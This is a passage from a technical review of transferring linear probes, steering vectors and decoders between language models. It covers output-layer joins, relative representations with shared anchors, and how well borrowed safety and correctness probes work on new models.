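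### Why reading transfers better than changing

One reason is in the formula for the map. Substituting the regression solution for the reverse map into the probe rule gives

$$M_{B\to A}^{\top} w = (X_B^{\top} X_B + \alpha I)^{-1} X_B^{\top} (X_A w)$$

Here $X_A w$ is the list of scores that A's probe gives to the neutral texts. The converted probe is therefore exactly what ridge regression would produce if it were fitted only to predict those scores from B's states. The rest of A's state doesn't have to be predictable, so a reverse map with an $R^2$ of 0.14 on truthfulness texts can still transfer a probe with 81% retention. Steering directions have no such guarantee, because the forward map is fitted to match states, without accounting for how B's later layers respond to an added vector that B would not have produced.

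Those later layers turn out to ignore most directions. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied this inside single models, so applying their results to transfer is an inference. Suppose someone adds a small vector $v$ to a hidden state $h$. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the resulting change in the model's output scores, $p$ the model's probabilities for the next token, and $r$ a list with a 1 for every token that expresses the concept and a 0 for the rest. The change in the concept's total probability is then approximately

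$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\cdot\;\sigma_p(r)\;\cdot\;\text{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

where $\sigma_p$ is a standard deviation and $\text{Corr}_p$ a correlation, both taken over the vocabulary and weighted by $p$. The product is large only if pushing along $v$ changes the output at all, the concept's tokens are already plausible at that point in the text, and the change favours those tokens over others.

A steering direction is easy to get wrong. Across four language models, the output was sensitive mainly to changes along the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the width. Those directions also changed with the context. The direction that best promoted a concept in one text kept at most 40% of its alignment in another, and under 10% in early layers. If a conversion error moves part of a steering vector into the other 99%, that part has little effect on the output. A probe can use any direction that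 separates the classes, whether or not the later layers respond to it.

Shafran and Geva also restricted probes to the span of 128 directions that strongly affect the output. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, but steering with the restricted probes improved by 17% in Llama and 118% in Gemma. So quite different vectors can detect a concept almost equally well and still differ greatly in their effects on the output.

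*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) tests steering directions meant to make Llama-3.1-70B call external tools less often. Steering with the direction of a probe that separated the relevant states perfectly (AUROC 1.000) left average tool use at 1.235, while steering with the mean difference, scaled to the same length, cut it to 0.235. In a study of errors on medical questions, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation between a probe's confidence on a question and how much steering helped there.

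The angle between a borrowed direction and the model's own doesn't determine whether the borrowed one will steer. The sentiment directions that Sadeghi and Becker moved into Gemma had 70 and 72% of the effect of Gemma's own mean difference, though they were no closer to it than directions computed from shuffled labels. Much of Gemma's mean difference lies along directions that don't carry the concept, so a vector can differ from it along those directions and still steer the right way. Similarly, in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), emotion directions found in text and moved with a map fitted on images had a cosine of only 0.18 to 0.29 with the new model's own directions but still shifted its responses selectively.

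A converted state can resemble the new model's own state without affecting what the model writes. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, trained a nonlinear map between small and mid-sized models. For three pairs, the converted state of a question was closer to the new model's own state for that question than to its states for 19 others in 45 to 50% of cases, against 5% for guessing. Inserting the converted states while the new model was writing had an effect in only one of these pairs, where the text matched the original question in 23% of trials, against 0% with a state from an unrelated question. The other two pairs, which both converted states for use in Mistral-7B, scored 0%. With 30 trials per pair, this is weak evidence.

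Steering a model is sometimes easier than reading its internal states, at least within one model. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, directions that make a model carry out a task such as naming a country's capital. When steered with one of them, Llama answered correctly 88% of the time. Applying the model's own output layer to its intermediate states, a common way of reading them, recovered the answer in about 6% of cases. A small nonlinear probe found the answer in five of ten such cases, so the choice of decoder explains part of the gap there.

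## Decoding one language model through another's output layer

Every language model already has a decoder, its output layer. In *Secure Linear Alignment of Large Language Models*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) decode one model's last hidden state with another model's output layer. For example, Qwen processes the whole prompt, and Llama's output layer produces the words.

The motive is privacy. A company could offer a classifier built on its own model, and a client with a different model could query it with encrypted states, without the company seeing the client's text or the client seeing the classifier's weights. Homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, is slow for a whole network but fast for a single matrix, so the scheme works only if a single matrix is enough to connect the two models.

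### How the join works

Fitting the map requires pairs of states, one from each model, but the models often split the same text into different tokens. Gorbett and Jana pair a token that ends at character $e$ in one model with the first token in the other model that ends at $e$ or later.

Suppose the new network splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able", which end at characters 2, 8 and 12, and the home network splits it into "unbel" and "ievable", which end at 5 and 12. Then "un" pairs with "unbel", and both "believ" and "able" pair with "ievable". Only in the last pair have the two networks read the same letters. In the first, the home network is three letters ahead. (The paper's appendix describes the search this way round. The main text describes the reverse, which puts the new network ahead instead.)

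They collect such pairs from 4,000 texts, either exam questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, or instructions from a set called Alpaca. Ridge regression then gives the matrix $M$ and shift $b$ that best turn the new network's last states into the home network's. To write a reply, the new network B reads the prompt and produces its last state $h_B$, and the home network A contributes only its output matrix $U_A$:

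$$P = \text{softmax}\big(U_A(Mh_B + b)\big) = \text{softmax}\big((U_A M)\,h_B + U_A b\big)$$

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The most probable token is added to the text, and the loop repeats for up to 128 tokens. The output matrix stays frozen throughout.

In the right-hand form, the join is equivalent to a new final matrix on top of network B. Network A's other layers don't process the prompt, so any information A has about the subject can affect the output only through $M$.

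### Whose answers come out

Gorbett and Jana gave four models 100 MMLU questions with four options each and stopped each reply at the first valid answer letter. The table shows accuracy in percent, with each model's own accuracy in brackets.

| New network | Through Gemma-3-270M's output layer (22) | Llama-3.2-1B's (42) | Llama-3-8B's (58) | Qwen2.5-7B's (70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M (22) | – | – | 20 | 21 |
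| Llama-3.2-1B (42) | – | – | 36 | 28 |
| Llama-3-8B (58) | 49 | 58 | – | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (70) | 68 | 69 | 68 | – |

Accuracy depends mainly on which network supplies the internal states. Qwen's states give 68 or 69% accuracy whichever output layer decodes them, including the one from Gemma-3-270M, a model that does no better than guessing on its own. Across the ten pairings, accuracy differs by about 5 points on average from the accuracy of the network that supplied the states, and by about 30 from that of the network that supplied the output layer.

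Gorbett and Jana describe an asymmetry in which mapping from a stronger model to a weaker one preserves accuracy and the reverse degrades it. Much of this asymmetry comes from the choice of comparison. Llama-3-8B's states score 48% through Qwen's output layer, which is 22 points below Qwen's own 70% but only 10 below Llama's own 58%. Weaker models do seem to lose somewhat more accuracy when their states are decoded through another model's output layer, but 100 questions are too few to establish that.

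With 100 questions, an accuracy $p$ has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{100}}$$

which is 4.7 points at 68% and 5.0 points at 48%. The 95% ranges are roughly 59 to 77% and 38 to 58%. If the two scores were independent, the 20-point gap between them would be 2.9 standard errors, so it is probably real. The 2 points between Qwen's own score and its score through Llama's output layer are well within the noise. So are the 10 points between that joined score and Llama's own 58%, at 1.5 standard errors. Qwen's 68% through Gemma's output layer is much better evidence, because it is 46 points above Gemma's own score. Another of the paper's tables lists 70% and 58% for the Qwen and Llama pair in place of 68% and 48%, so one of these results moves by 10 points within the same paper.

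The map is fitted to reproduce Llama's states but doesn't reproduce Llama's answers, probably because least squares predicts an average. Suppose that Qwen is about to answer B on 100 of the fitted questions, and that Llama is about to answer B on 60 of them and something else on the other 40. The regression can't identify those 40 from Qwen's states, so it maps all 100 states close to Llama's average state for the group, which leans towards B. Llama's output layer then gives B every time, which matches Qwen's answer on all 100 questions but Llama's on only 60.

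Accuracy alone can't confirm this account. Comparing the decoded answers with Qwen's own on each question, especially those Qwen gets wrong, would test it directly. Even a perfect match would have limited value as prediction, because anyone with Qwen's last state can multiply it by Qwen's own output matrix to get Qwen's answer. Predicting a network's output from its states is more useful when the states come from earlier layers.

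### Writing whole replies

A written reply is a long run of tokens in which each error affects the next step, whereas a multiple-choice answer needs only one correct letter. Gorbett and Jana tested written replies using 34 pairs of models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. Two language models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, graded the replies to 100 Alpaca prompts on a scale of 1 to 10.

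The paper lists scores for 29 of the pairs. Eleven scored between 3.9 and 4.7, and seven other pairs of fairly large models scored between 1.1 and 1.9. In the remaining eleven, the new network had about a billion parameters or fewer, and none scored above 1.83. The larger models scored 6.5 to 7.1 on their own, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, scored 4.0. By these grades, the best joins of 7- to 14-billion-parameter models therefore write about as well as Qwen2.5-0.5B does alone. Gorbett and Jana put the joins at 60 to 70% of the native scores, but the scale starts at 1, which raises these percentages. Llama-3-8B's states through Qwen2.5-14B's output layer scored 4.31, against 7.05 for Llama alone. Measured from 1, that is 3.31 out of 6.05, or 55%.

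Human raters gave a similar ranking. They scored 200 replies from 1 to 5 for English, quality and coherence without knowing which system had written them. Good joins averaged 3.0 and poor ones 1.1, compared with 4.5 for large models alone and 2.5 for small models alone. The test included only four joined pairs, two from each end of the range, so it supports the difference between good and poor joins but not the order of the pairs in between.

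Tokenizer agreement between the two models predicts which joins work. Gorbett and Jana measure it with the *exact match rate*, the fraction of positions at which two tokenizers produce the same token for the same text. Across 23 pairs of larger models, this rate correlated with the grades at $r = 0.898$. The correlation is almost the same, 0.91, for the 18 such pairs in the published list. But the points form two clusters, and the correlation falls to about 0.4 among the eleven successful pairs alone. The match rate therefore predicts whether a join works much better than it predicts how well a working join writes.

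The match rate is not the only factor that affects the score. Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, and Qwen2.5-14B have a match rate of 0.672 in either direction, but Nemo's states scored 4.13 through Qwen's output layer, while Qwen's states scored 1.86 through Nemo's. Gorbett and Jana don't explain the difference.

Tokenizers may matter so much because the networks' states are paired by characters. When tokens end at different places, the regression is fitted to pairs in which one network has processed more text than the other, so it predicts the next token from a state for a slightly different point in the text. The sample replies show errors of this kind, such as "Compani on" and "C at s", even from a join that mostly writes coherent English. Multiple-choice tests don't reveal these errors, because every tokenizer can produce the letters A to D. Qwen's states scored 68% through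 Gemma's output layer even though the two tokenizers match at only about 23% of positions.

The size threshold is less precise than the tokenizer result. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B have identical tokenizers, yet the smaller model's states scored only 1.83 through the larger model's output layer. The smallest new network in a successful join was Qwen3-4B, so the threshold for the network that supplies the states lies between one and four billion parameters. A weak new network doesn't fully explain the failures, because Gemma-3-270M scored 3.40 by itself but at most 1.06 in a join.

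None of these grades measures whether a joined pair writes what the new network would have written. Gorbett and Jana compared the joined pair's text with each model's own replies, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning). Good joins scored above 0.7 against both models. Two competent replies to the same prompt resemble each other, so these scores don't identify either model as the source.

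### Maps fitted on unrelated text

The classification tests are closer to the privacy scheme. They use embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. The home network's owner trains a linear classifier on that network's vectors. The client converts its own network's vectors with an affine map and applies the unchanged classifier.

The map loses little accuracy when it is fitted on the texts that trained the classifier. This is the easy case, because those texts already fall into the classifier's categories. Gorbett and Jana also fitted the map on Wikipedia articles and IMDB film reviews instead. The table shows accuracy in percent when OpenAI's embedding model is the home network and Qwen's is the new one. The last column shows the accuracy of a classifier trained from scratch on Qwen's vectors for 128 labelled examples.

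| Task | OpenAI's own vectors | Map fitted on the task's texts | Map fitted on unrelated text | Fresh classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment, 2 classes | 94.4 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 92.8 |
| News topics, 4 classes | 92.7 | 91.9 | 79.7 | 87.1 |
| Encyclopedia topics, 14 classes | 99.1 | 98.7 | 66.7 | 83.4 |
| Question types, 6 classes | 96.4 | 95.6 | 58.4 | 82.8 |

Sentiment classification still works, probably because the texts used to fit the map included film reviews. Performance drops sharply on the other tasks, likely for the same reason that the Czech steering direction in the previous section failed to transfer. In the paper's main comparison, the map fitted to unrelated text beat a new classifier trained on 64 labelled examples in 17 of the 24 combinations of models and tasks, but it beat one trained on 128 examples in only 5.

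Adding a few texts from the task to the fitting set recovers much of the lost accuracy. With 128 such texts, Gorbett and Jana raised accuracy for this pair to 95.8% on encyclopedia topics and 83.6% on question types. The regression doesn't use these texts' labels, so a client could improve the map without labelling anything. The labels in all these tasks describe the input, not either model's mistakes.

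### The layer sweep

Gorbett and Jana also repeated the multiple-choice test with states from earlier layers of the new network. Accuracy was 0% at the middle layers and jumped only at the last one or two. The design of this experiment doesn't support the conclusion that two language models become compatible only in their last layers.

The sweep sends each converted state straight through the home network's output layer, so a state from the middle of the new network skips the second half of both networks. If the map reproduces the home network's state at the same depth, even a perfect map gives the output layer a state that the home network has only half processed. If it instead predicts the home network's final state, a single matrix has to replace all the skipped layers.

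The joined network almost certainly scored 0% because it never produced a valid letter. Always answering with one of the four letters would have scored about 25%.

Decoding a single network's middle layers through its own output layer, a technique called the *logit lens*, fails in much the same way. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), it recovered the right token there only 5 to 8% of the time. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) counts a layer as correct if the model's final choice is among that layer's top three tokens. By that measure, Kimi-Audio, a model that processes speech, scored zero at every layer before the 19th, and its score rose sharply at the 21st. Another audio model, Qwen2.5-Omni, reached 40% in its middle layers, so the depth at which the logit lens starts to work differs between models.

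A model's internal state can carry an answer even when the logit lens gives that answer a low score. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) showed this for multiple-choice questions in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, using activation patching. They ran a model on a question whose correct option was A, and again with the options rearranged so that the correct one was B. Then they copied the last token's state at one layer from the second run into the first. If the model now answered B, the copied state already carried the choice. In Olmo 7B Instruct, a 32-layer model, copying the state from layer 24 switched the answer, but the letter's logit lens score rose most at layers 26 and 29. More generally, information that later layers rely on may never appear among the top-ranked tokens (*PatchLens*, 2026).

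A trained map can read a network's middle layers somewhat better. The *tuned lens*, from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), fits a matrix $A_\ell$ and a shift $b_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$ of one network and predicts

$$P_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(U(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training brings $P_\ell$ as close as possible to the network's final probabilities, whereas Gorbett and Jana's objective is to match hidden states. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), this training helps most in the early layers, where the output layer alone is unreliable. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, a single linear map per layer raised accuracy in the middle of the network from 5–8% to 30–36%, which is still far from complete even though no second network was involved.

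The sweep's last two rows are identical, which may also be an artefact. According to the *Transformers documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used software library, the last entry in the list of hidden states usually, but not always, matches the separately returned final state. If the sweep recorded one state under both names, the jump happens at a single layer. Gorbett and Jana don't name the library they used, so this explanation is a guess.

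### What the tiny residual measures

Gorbett and Jana also report a residual at machine precision, about the size of a computer's rounding error, for a fit to 1.55 million pairs of states. If this residual measured the distance between converted and real states, the map would be perfect, and the 0% at the middle layers would look like an incompatibility that good maps can't fix.

It can't be that distance. For each entry of the home network's state, the map has one weight per entry of the new network's state plus a shift, or about 3,600 numbers for Qwen2.5-7B. These can satisfy 1.55 million equations only if one network's states are an exact affine copy of the other's. In that case, Llama's output layer would also give Llama's answers and so score 58%. Gorbett and Jana's loss curves for another pair, Olmo-3-7B and Llama-3-8B, level off at about 0.86 on held-out text.

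The residual probably measures how accurately the computer solved the equations that define the regression,

$$(Z_B^{\top} Z_B + \lambda I)\,W = Z_B^{\top} Z_A$$

where the rows of $Z_B$ and $Z_A$ hold the paired states, $W$ is the map and $\lambda$ is a small penalty. A solver can satisfy these almost exactly however badly the map fits. Suppose the map is a single number $w$, there is no penalty, and the two pairs are (1, 1) and (1, 3). The equation is $2w = 4$, and $w = 2$ solves it with a residual of exactly zero. Yet the map predicts 2 for both pairs and misses each by 1.

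The sweep shows only that no matrix fitted in this way turned the middle states into usable next-token scores. Two networks' middle layers may still match, and the probes moved between middle layers in the previous section suggest that they often do. The joins by Chen and colleagues also suggest this and, unlike the sweep, include running the home network's remaining layers.

The results of those joins also depended on which part was borrowed. A larger model's states passed through a smaller model's late layers did worse than the smaller model alone, but Qwen's final states passed through Llama's output layer did at least as well as Llama. Late layers still have computation to do, so a weaker model's late layers limit the result, while an output layer only reads out a prediction already computed by the network that produced the states.

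## Describing each network's states by their distance to shared examples

A fitted map connects only one pair of networks, so using one probe on ten new models takes ten maps. *Relative representations* avoid fitted maps by replacing each hidden state with a list of its similarities to the same network's states for a fixed set of examples, called *anchors*. Every network uses the same anchors in the same order, so each entry in the list refers to the same example across networks. A decoder trained on one network's lists can then run unchanged on another's.

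### Examples as coordinates

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, started from an observation about a small autoencoder that they trained several times on handwritten digits. Each run put the digits in different places, but the distances between digits were approximately the same every time. For an input $x$ with hidden state $h(x)$, and anchors $a_1, \dots, a_k$, they define

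$$r(x) = \big[\text{sim}(h(x), h(a_1)),\; \dots,\; \text{sim}(h(x), h(a_k))\big], \qquad \text{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The function sim is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. In the restaurant example, the two favourable reviews are the anchors, and a new review has the state (1, 2) in network A. The table gives the new review's relative representation in A, in B, and in two altered versions.

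| Version | Long anchor | Short anchor | New review | Relative representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | (0.8, 0) |
| B (A rotated by 90 degrees) | (−1, 2) | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) | (0.8, 0) |
| B with every state shifted by (3, 0) | (2, 2) | (4, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 0.95) |
| A with first entries doubled, second halved | (4, 0.5) | (4, −0.5) | (2, 1) | (0.94, 0.83) |

The rotation changes every state but leaves the angles to the anchors at 37 and 90 degrees. A probe that adds the two similarities scores favourable reviews above unfavourable ones in both A and B, because the anchors' states sum to (4, 0) in A and (0, 4) in B, and each sum points in the direction that represents favourability in that network.

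The last two rows show what the method assumes. Moschella and colleagues assume that the states from two training runs differ only by transformations that preserve angles, such as rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling. Shifts and unequal stretching both break this assumption. To avoid shifts, they rely on the normalisation steps inside most networks to keep the states centred.

The method also discards the length of each state, along with anything the network encodes in it. For example, states (1, 2) and (10, 20) get the same description. Anchors that point in similar directions add little, and if the anchors miss some directions altogether, the description barely reflects how states vary along them. Both networks must still process the same anchors, but a few hundred are enough and they need no labels.

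Moschella and colleagues compared two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, trained on different text. Across 20,000 shared words, a word's raw vector in one set was never near its vector in the other. When they instead described each word by its similarity to 300 random anchor words, its closest match in the other set was usually the word itself. The two sets shared only about half of a word's ten nearest neighbours.

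### Whitening and learned anchors

In his doctoral thesis, Moschella (2024), in *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks*, treats two limits of the approach at length. Often nobody knows what kind of transformation separates two networks, and sometimes there are few known shared examples. Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, address the first by replacing cosine similarity with

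$$s(x, a) = (h(x) - \mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h(a) - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average state in that network and $\Sigma$ the covariance of its states. Subtracting $\mu$ removes shifts, and $\Sigma^{-1}$ undoes stretching. If a second network's states are $Ah + c$ for some invertible matrix $A$, its mean is $A\mu + c$ and its covariance is $A\Sigma A^{\top}$, so its similarity is

$$\big(A(h(x)-\mu)\big)^{\top} (A\Sigma A^{\top})^{-1} A(h(a)-\mu) = (h(x)-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h(a)-\mu)$$

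When the mean and covariance come from the four original reviews, the new review's description is (2.5, −1.5) in all four rows of the table. In practice, the cancellation is only approximate. Estimating a covariance matrix with thousands of rows is unstable, so Svendsen and colleagues blend the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix. An invertible matrix also can't relate two networks of different widths.

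They also replace each anchor with a weighted average of many examples. All the networks share the weights, which are chosen in training without using the new network. Averaging cancels some of the quirks in how each network represents a single example. Training also pushes the anchors to cover the data and to point in different directions. However, this method needs more paired inputs. On photographs, the gains levelled off only after 5,000 to 10,000 of them, which is close to the 12,800 texts that Sadeghi and Becker used to fit their affine maps.

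Svendsen and colleagues trained classifiers on one pretrained network's descriptions and applied them to another's. The photographs fall into 20 categories. The reviews are of Amazon products and in different languages, each processed by a network for its language. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which account for both missed cases and false alarms.

| Home → new network | Random anchors, cosine | Learned anchors, whitened | Classifier trained on the new network |
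|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: RexNet → small vision transformer | 71 | 88 | 90 |
| Photographs: base vision transformer → RexNet | 53 | 78 | 82 |
| Reviews: German → French | 67 | 92 | 94 |
| Reviews: Chinese → English | 72 | 88 | 90 |

Both changes were necessary. Whitening with random anchors often did worse than cosine similarity, and learned anchors did little for cosine similarity.

The contrast was larger between four small language models. For each sentence, Svendsen and colleagues took one model's description and searched for the nearest description from another model. With random anchors and cosine similarity, the nearest description belonged to the same sentence at most 10% of the time and usually under 2%, compared with 82 to 96% with their method. The sentences came from templates, and the test checked only whether the two descriptions came from the same sentence.

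### One probe for many language models

Bakker and Louizos mostly succeed in moving probes with random anchors and plain angles, though these nearly failed that lookup test. The two results are compatible because the lookup works only if the whole list matches, whereas a probe needs only one weighted sum of the list's entries to keep its meaning.

They also remove the choice of layer. For a model with $L$ layers, they join the states of every layer into one long vector and measure the angle between an input's vector and each anchor's:

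$$g(x) = \big[h_0(x), \dots, h_{L-1}(x)\big], \qquad R(x)_j = \arccos\left(\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_j)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_j)\rVert}\right)$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, this turns 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers into 300 angles, or 600 in the safety tests, which use more anchors. The layers aren't rescaled before they are joined, so layers with longer state vectors have more influence on the angles. The probe is a logistic regression on these angles. Once fitted, it stays frozen, as do the average and spread used to standardise each angle. Preparing a new model requires one pass over the anchors and no labels.

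Anchors are random training examples, and their number matters little. On multiple-choice questions, 100 anchors worked about as well as 400, and in a larger experiment 300 anchors scored two points higher than 1,000.

The question-answering and safety tests used six models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, with three to eight billion parameters. Several of them solved too few problems for the mathematics test, which used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B instead. Each model served in turn as the new network, with the others as home networks. Bakker and Louizos report the average score over all home networks and a "calibrated" score, for which they pick the home network whose probe works best on the remaining home networks, without using labels from the new network.

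Equal width does not explain the successes, because ordinary probes copied between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which are equally wide, also scored at chance on the safety tests, averaging 49.7.

### Labels about the question and labels about the model

The table groups the tasks by whether the label depends on the question alone or on what the particular model does. Retention here compares a probe borrowed from another model with one fitted on the new model's own anchored descriptions.

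| What the probe predicts | Label depends on | Retention, average home network | Retention, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct option | the question | 89% | 90.7% |
| The option the model is about to choose | the model | 98% | 99.1% |
| Whether the model's reply is unsafe | the model's reply | 76% | 85.0% |
| Whether the model's maths solution will be correct | the model's solution | 79% | 88.1% |

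The second row is the best evidence so far that one network's decoder can read another network's particular output. The six models often chose wrongly on two-option TruthfulQA questions, so a decoder that always recovered the correct option would predict their choices with an AUROC of only about 69. Borrowed probes averaged 97.0. Because models share some misconceptions, a decoder with access only to the question could score above 69, but hardly as high as 97. The probes must be reading the new model's own choice, even when that choice is wrong.

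The probe's input includes the final state, from which the model's own output layer would give the same choice, so this is less useful as prediction than it looks, as with Gorbett and Jana's joins. The probes also did worse when the choice was harder. In another test, each model judged whether its own earlier reply was safe by answering A or B. A small nonlinear probe on a model's own descriptions predicted that answer with an AUROC of 99.8 on BeaverTails prompts. Borrowed probes averaged 72.3, or 89.0 with calibration.

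For the correct option, borrowed probes were within 0.6 points of the new model's own after calibration on SciQ and the general-knowledge questions of MMLU. On two-option TruthfulQA, they scored 73.1 against 89.1 for the new model's own probes, and most of that gap came from Llama-3.2-3B. That model answered only 55.8% of the questions correctly, and probes borrowed from the other five averaged 46.4 on it, although its own probe did well. Across all 36 combinations of model and question set, the rank correlation between the new model's accuracy and the borrowed probes' score was 0.976.

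This pattern could arise if the probes largely learn to predict which option a network will choose, though Bakker and Louizos don't test this. An accurate home network usually chooses the correct option, so a probe trained to identify the correct option may largely learn to identify the chosen one. On a new network that is wrong almost half the time, the probe would still identify the chosen option, but that would be weak evidence of which option is correct. If so, some of the 90.7% retention comes from predicting the new network's choice on questions it gets right. Scoring the probes only on questions that the new network gets wrong would show how much.

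The same explanation would account for an odd result on models of different sizes. Bakker and Louizos fitted probes for the correct option on three Llama models, using questions from all MMLU subjects, and applied each probe to all three models. The table gives AUROC without calibration.

| Home network | Tested on 1B | Tested on 8B | Tested on 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 68.2 | 86.5 | 94.8 |
| 8B | 51.2 | 87.3 | 95.3 |
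| 70B | 50.5 | 76.0 | 96.0 |

The probe from the one-billion-parameter model scored 68.2 on that model and 94.8 on the 70-billion-parameter model, where the large model's own probe scored 96.0. If the probe detects which option the model favours, it should do better on a model that favours the right one. Developing a probe on the small model would take far less compute. No probe from a larger model did better than chance on the one-billion-parameter model.

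The remaining two labels, unsafe replies and correct solutions, depend on both the model's output and the question. A dangerous request makes an unsafe reply more likely from any model, and a hard problem makes a wrong solution more likely. For mathematics, the probe takes the average state over the first 128 tokens of a solution and predicts whether the finished solution will be right. Calibrated borrowed probes scored 78.0, about the same as ordinary probes trained on each new model's raw states at one layer (77.9). The new model's own anchored probe scored 81.8. Bakker and Louizos did not rescore the probes on problems that one model solved and another didn't, so a probe that had learned only how hard each problem is could achieve much of the borrowed probes' score.

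### Where the transfer fails

For three newer models from outside the pools, Bakker and Louizos fixed the probes and the choice of home network beforehand. AUROC scores stayed high for question answering, at 90.2 to 94.4 for the correct option and 98.6 to 99.6 for the chosen one, but often did not for the other tasks.

| New model | Task | Probe trained on it | Borrowed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | correct maths solution | 78.7 | 52.4 |
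| GPT-OSS-20B | unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 85.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 73.1 | 66.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 85.6 | 63.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 86.9 | 72.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B | unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 95.1 | 79.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 89.6 | 87.6 |

The clearest failure is in mathematics, and halving the training data left it almost unchanged, at 53.1 against 78.5. GPT-OSS is the only model in the maths test that routes each token through selected specialised sub-networks. Bakker and Louizos suggest this may contribute to the failure, but they can't separate it from other differences. GPT-OSS also reasons at length before answering, so its first 128 tokens may be a different kind of text from the other models' openings.

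The BeaverTails results are much noisier. Only 1.5% of GPT-OSS's replies to those prompts were unsafe, or about three in a test set of 200, and its score of 57.5 has a standard error of 12.6.

AUROC also understates the loss for a monitor that must rarely raise false alarms. At a 10% false-alarm rate, calibrated transfer reduced the share of unsafe replies that a probe caught from 65.9% to 53.0% on Toxic-chat and, as reported earlier, from 82.0% to 63.5% on BeaverTails. In mathematics, the share of correct solutions the probe recognised fell from 49.1% to 38.7%. On TruthfulQA, transferred probes identified only 34.0% of correct options.

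Suppose that 50 of 1,000 replies are unsafe, and that each probe has a 10% false-alarm rate, so it wrongly flags 95 of the 950 safe replies. A BeaverTails probe borrowed from another model would catch about 32 of the unsafe replies, while the model's own probe would catch 41. The borrowed probe would therefore miss about 18 unsafe replies, twice as many as the 9 missed by the model's own probe.

Transfer also depends on which network the probe comes from. On the safety tasks, probes from Mistral-7B averaged 66.4 on other models, while probes from each of the other five averaged between 82 and 88. Mistral's BeaverTails probe scored 42.9 on Llama-3.1-8B, which is worse than guessing. Other models' probes still worked well on Mistral, at 84.4. Probes transferred only about four points better between models of the same family, such as Qwen2.5, and no better between models of similar size.

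An auditor would want some warning of such failures before trusting a probe trained on another model. Bakker and Louizos tested whether the distances between anchors, which can be computed without labels, are more similar between models whose probes transfer well. The correlation was only 0.146, too weak to predict these failures.

More flexible probes transferred less reliably. A small nonlinear probe averaged 57.7 on BeaverTails and 62.9 on Toxic-chat when it was moved to other networks but kept the scaling from the one it was trained on. Rescaling each angle by its average and spread over the new network's own anchors raised these scores to 76.5 and 78.0. The same adjustment barely changed the linear probes' scores.

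Transferring probes to a new dataset as well as a new model had mixed results. When a maths probe was transferred to a new model and to GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it scored 70.5, compared with 63.0 for an ordinary probe that changed dataset but not model. Safety probes transferred from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat and to a new model scored only 65.1, and adding unlabelled Toxic-chat prompts to the anchors did not reliably help.

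The method did well when a model was only updated. Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 examples to refuse unsafe requests. Ordinary probes for harmful prompts lost 4.8 to 9.8 points of AUROC, while anchored probes that joined six layers lost 0.1 to 4.2. Joining the layers seems to have mattered more than the anchors, since anchored probes on single layers lost up to 13 points on the larger model. The comparison did not include an ordinary probe on the same six joined layers, which would have shown how much the anchors contributed.

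### Sharing a decoder and training an adapter for each model

Some systems train a small component for each new network so that they can use a more capable shared decoder. ACT-ViT, which Guy Bar-Shalom and colleagues introduced in 2025, detects false statements by language models. As Bakker and Louizos describe it, ACT-ViT treats a model's hidden states at all layers and tokens as something like an image. Each language model has its own linear adapter, which converts these states to a common format, and a vision transformer shared by all the models classifies the result. The transformer learns from labelled states from several models and datasets.

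A test of ACT-ViT within single models shows how to separate the question's contribution to such a score from the answer's. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) reports ACT-ViT's AUROC for detecting false answers by Qwen2.5-7B to TruthfulQA questions. The score was 87.6 when the data were split by answer, so that training and test sets could share questions, and 85.4 when they were split by question. It fell to 78.5 when only answers to the same question were compared, which rules out any help from knowing which questions are hard. On TyDi QA, this last restriction lowered the score by less than one point. Bakker and Louizos could apply the same check to their maths probes by collecting several solutions to each problem from each model.

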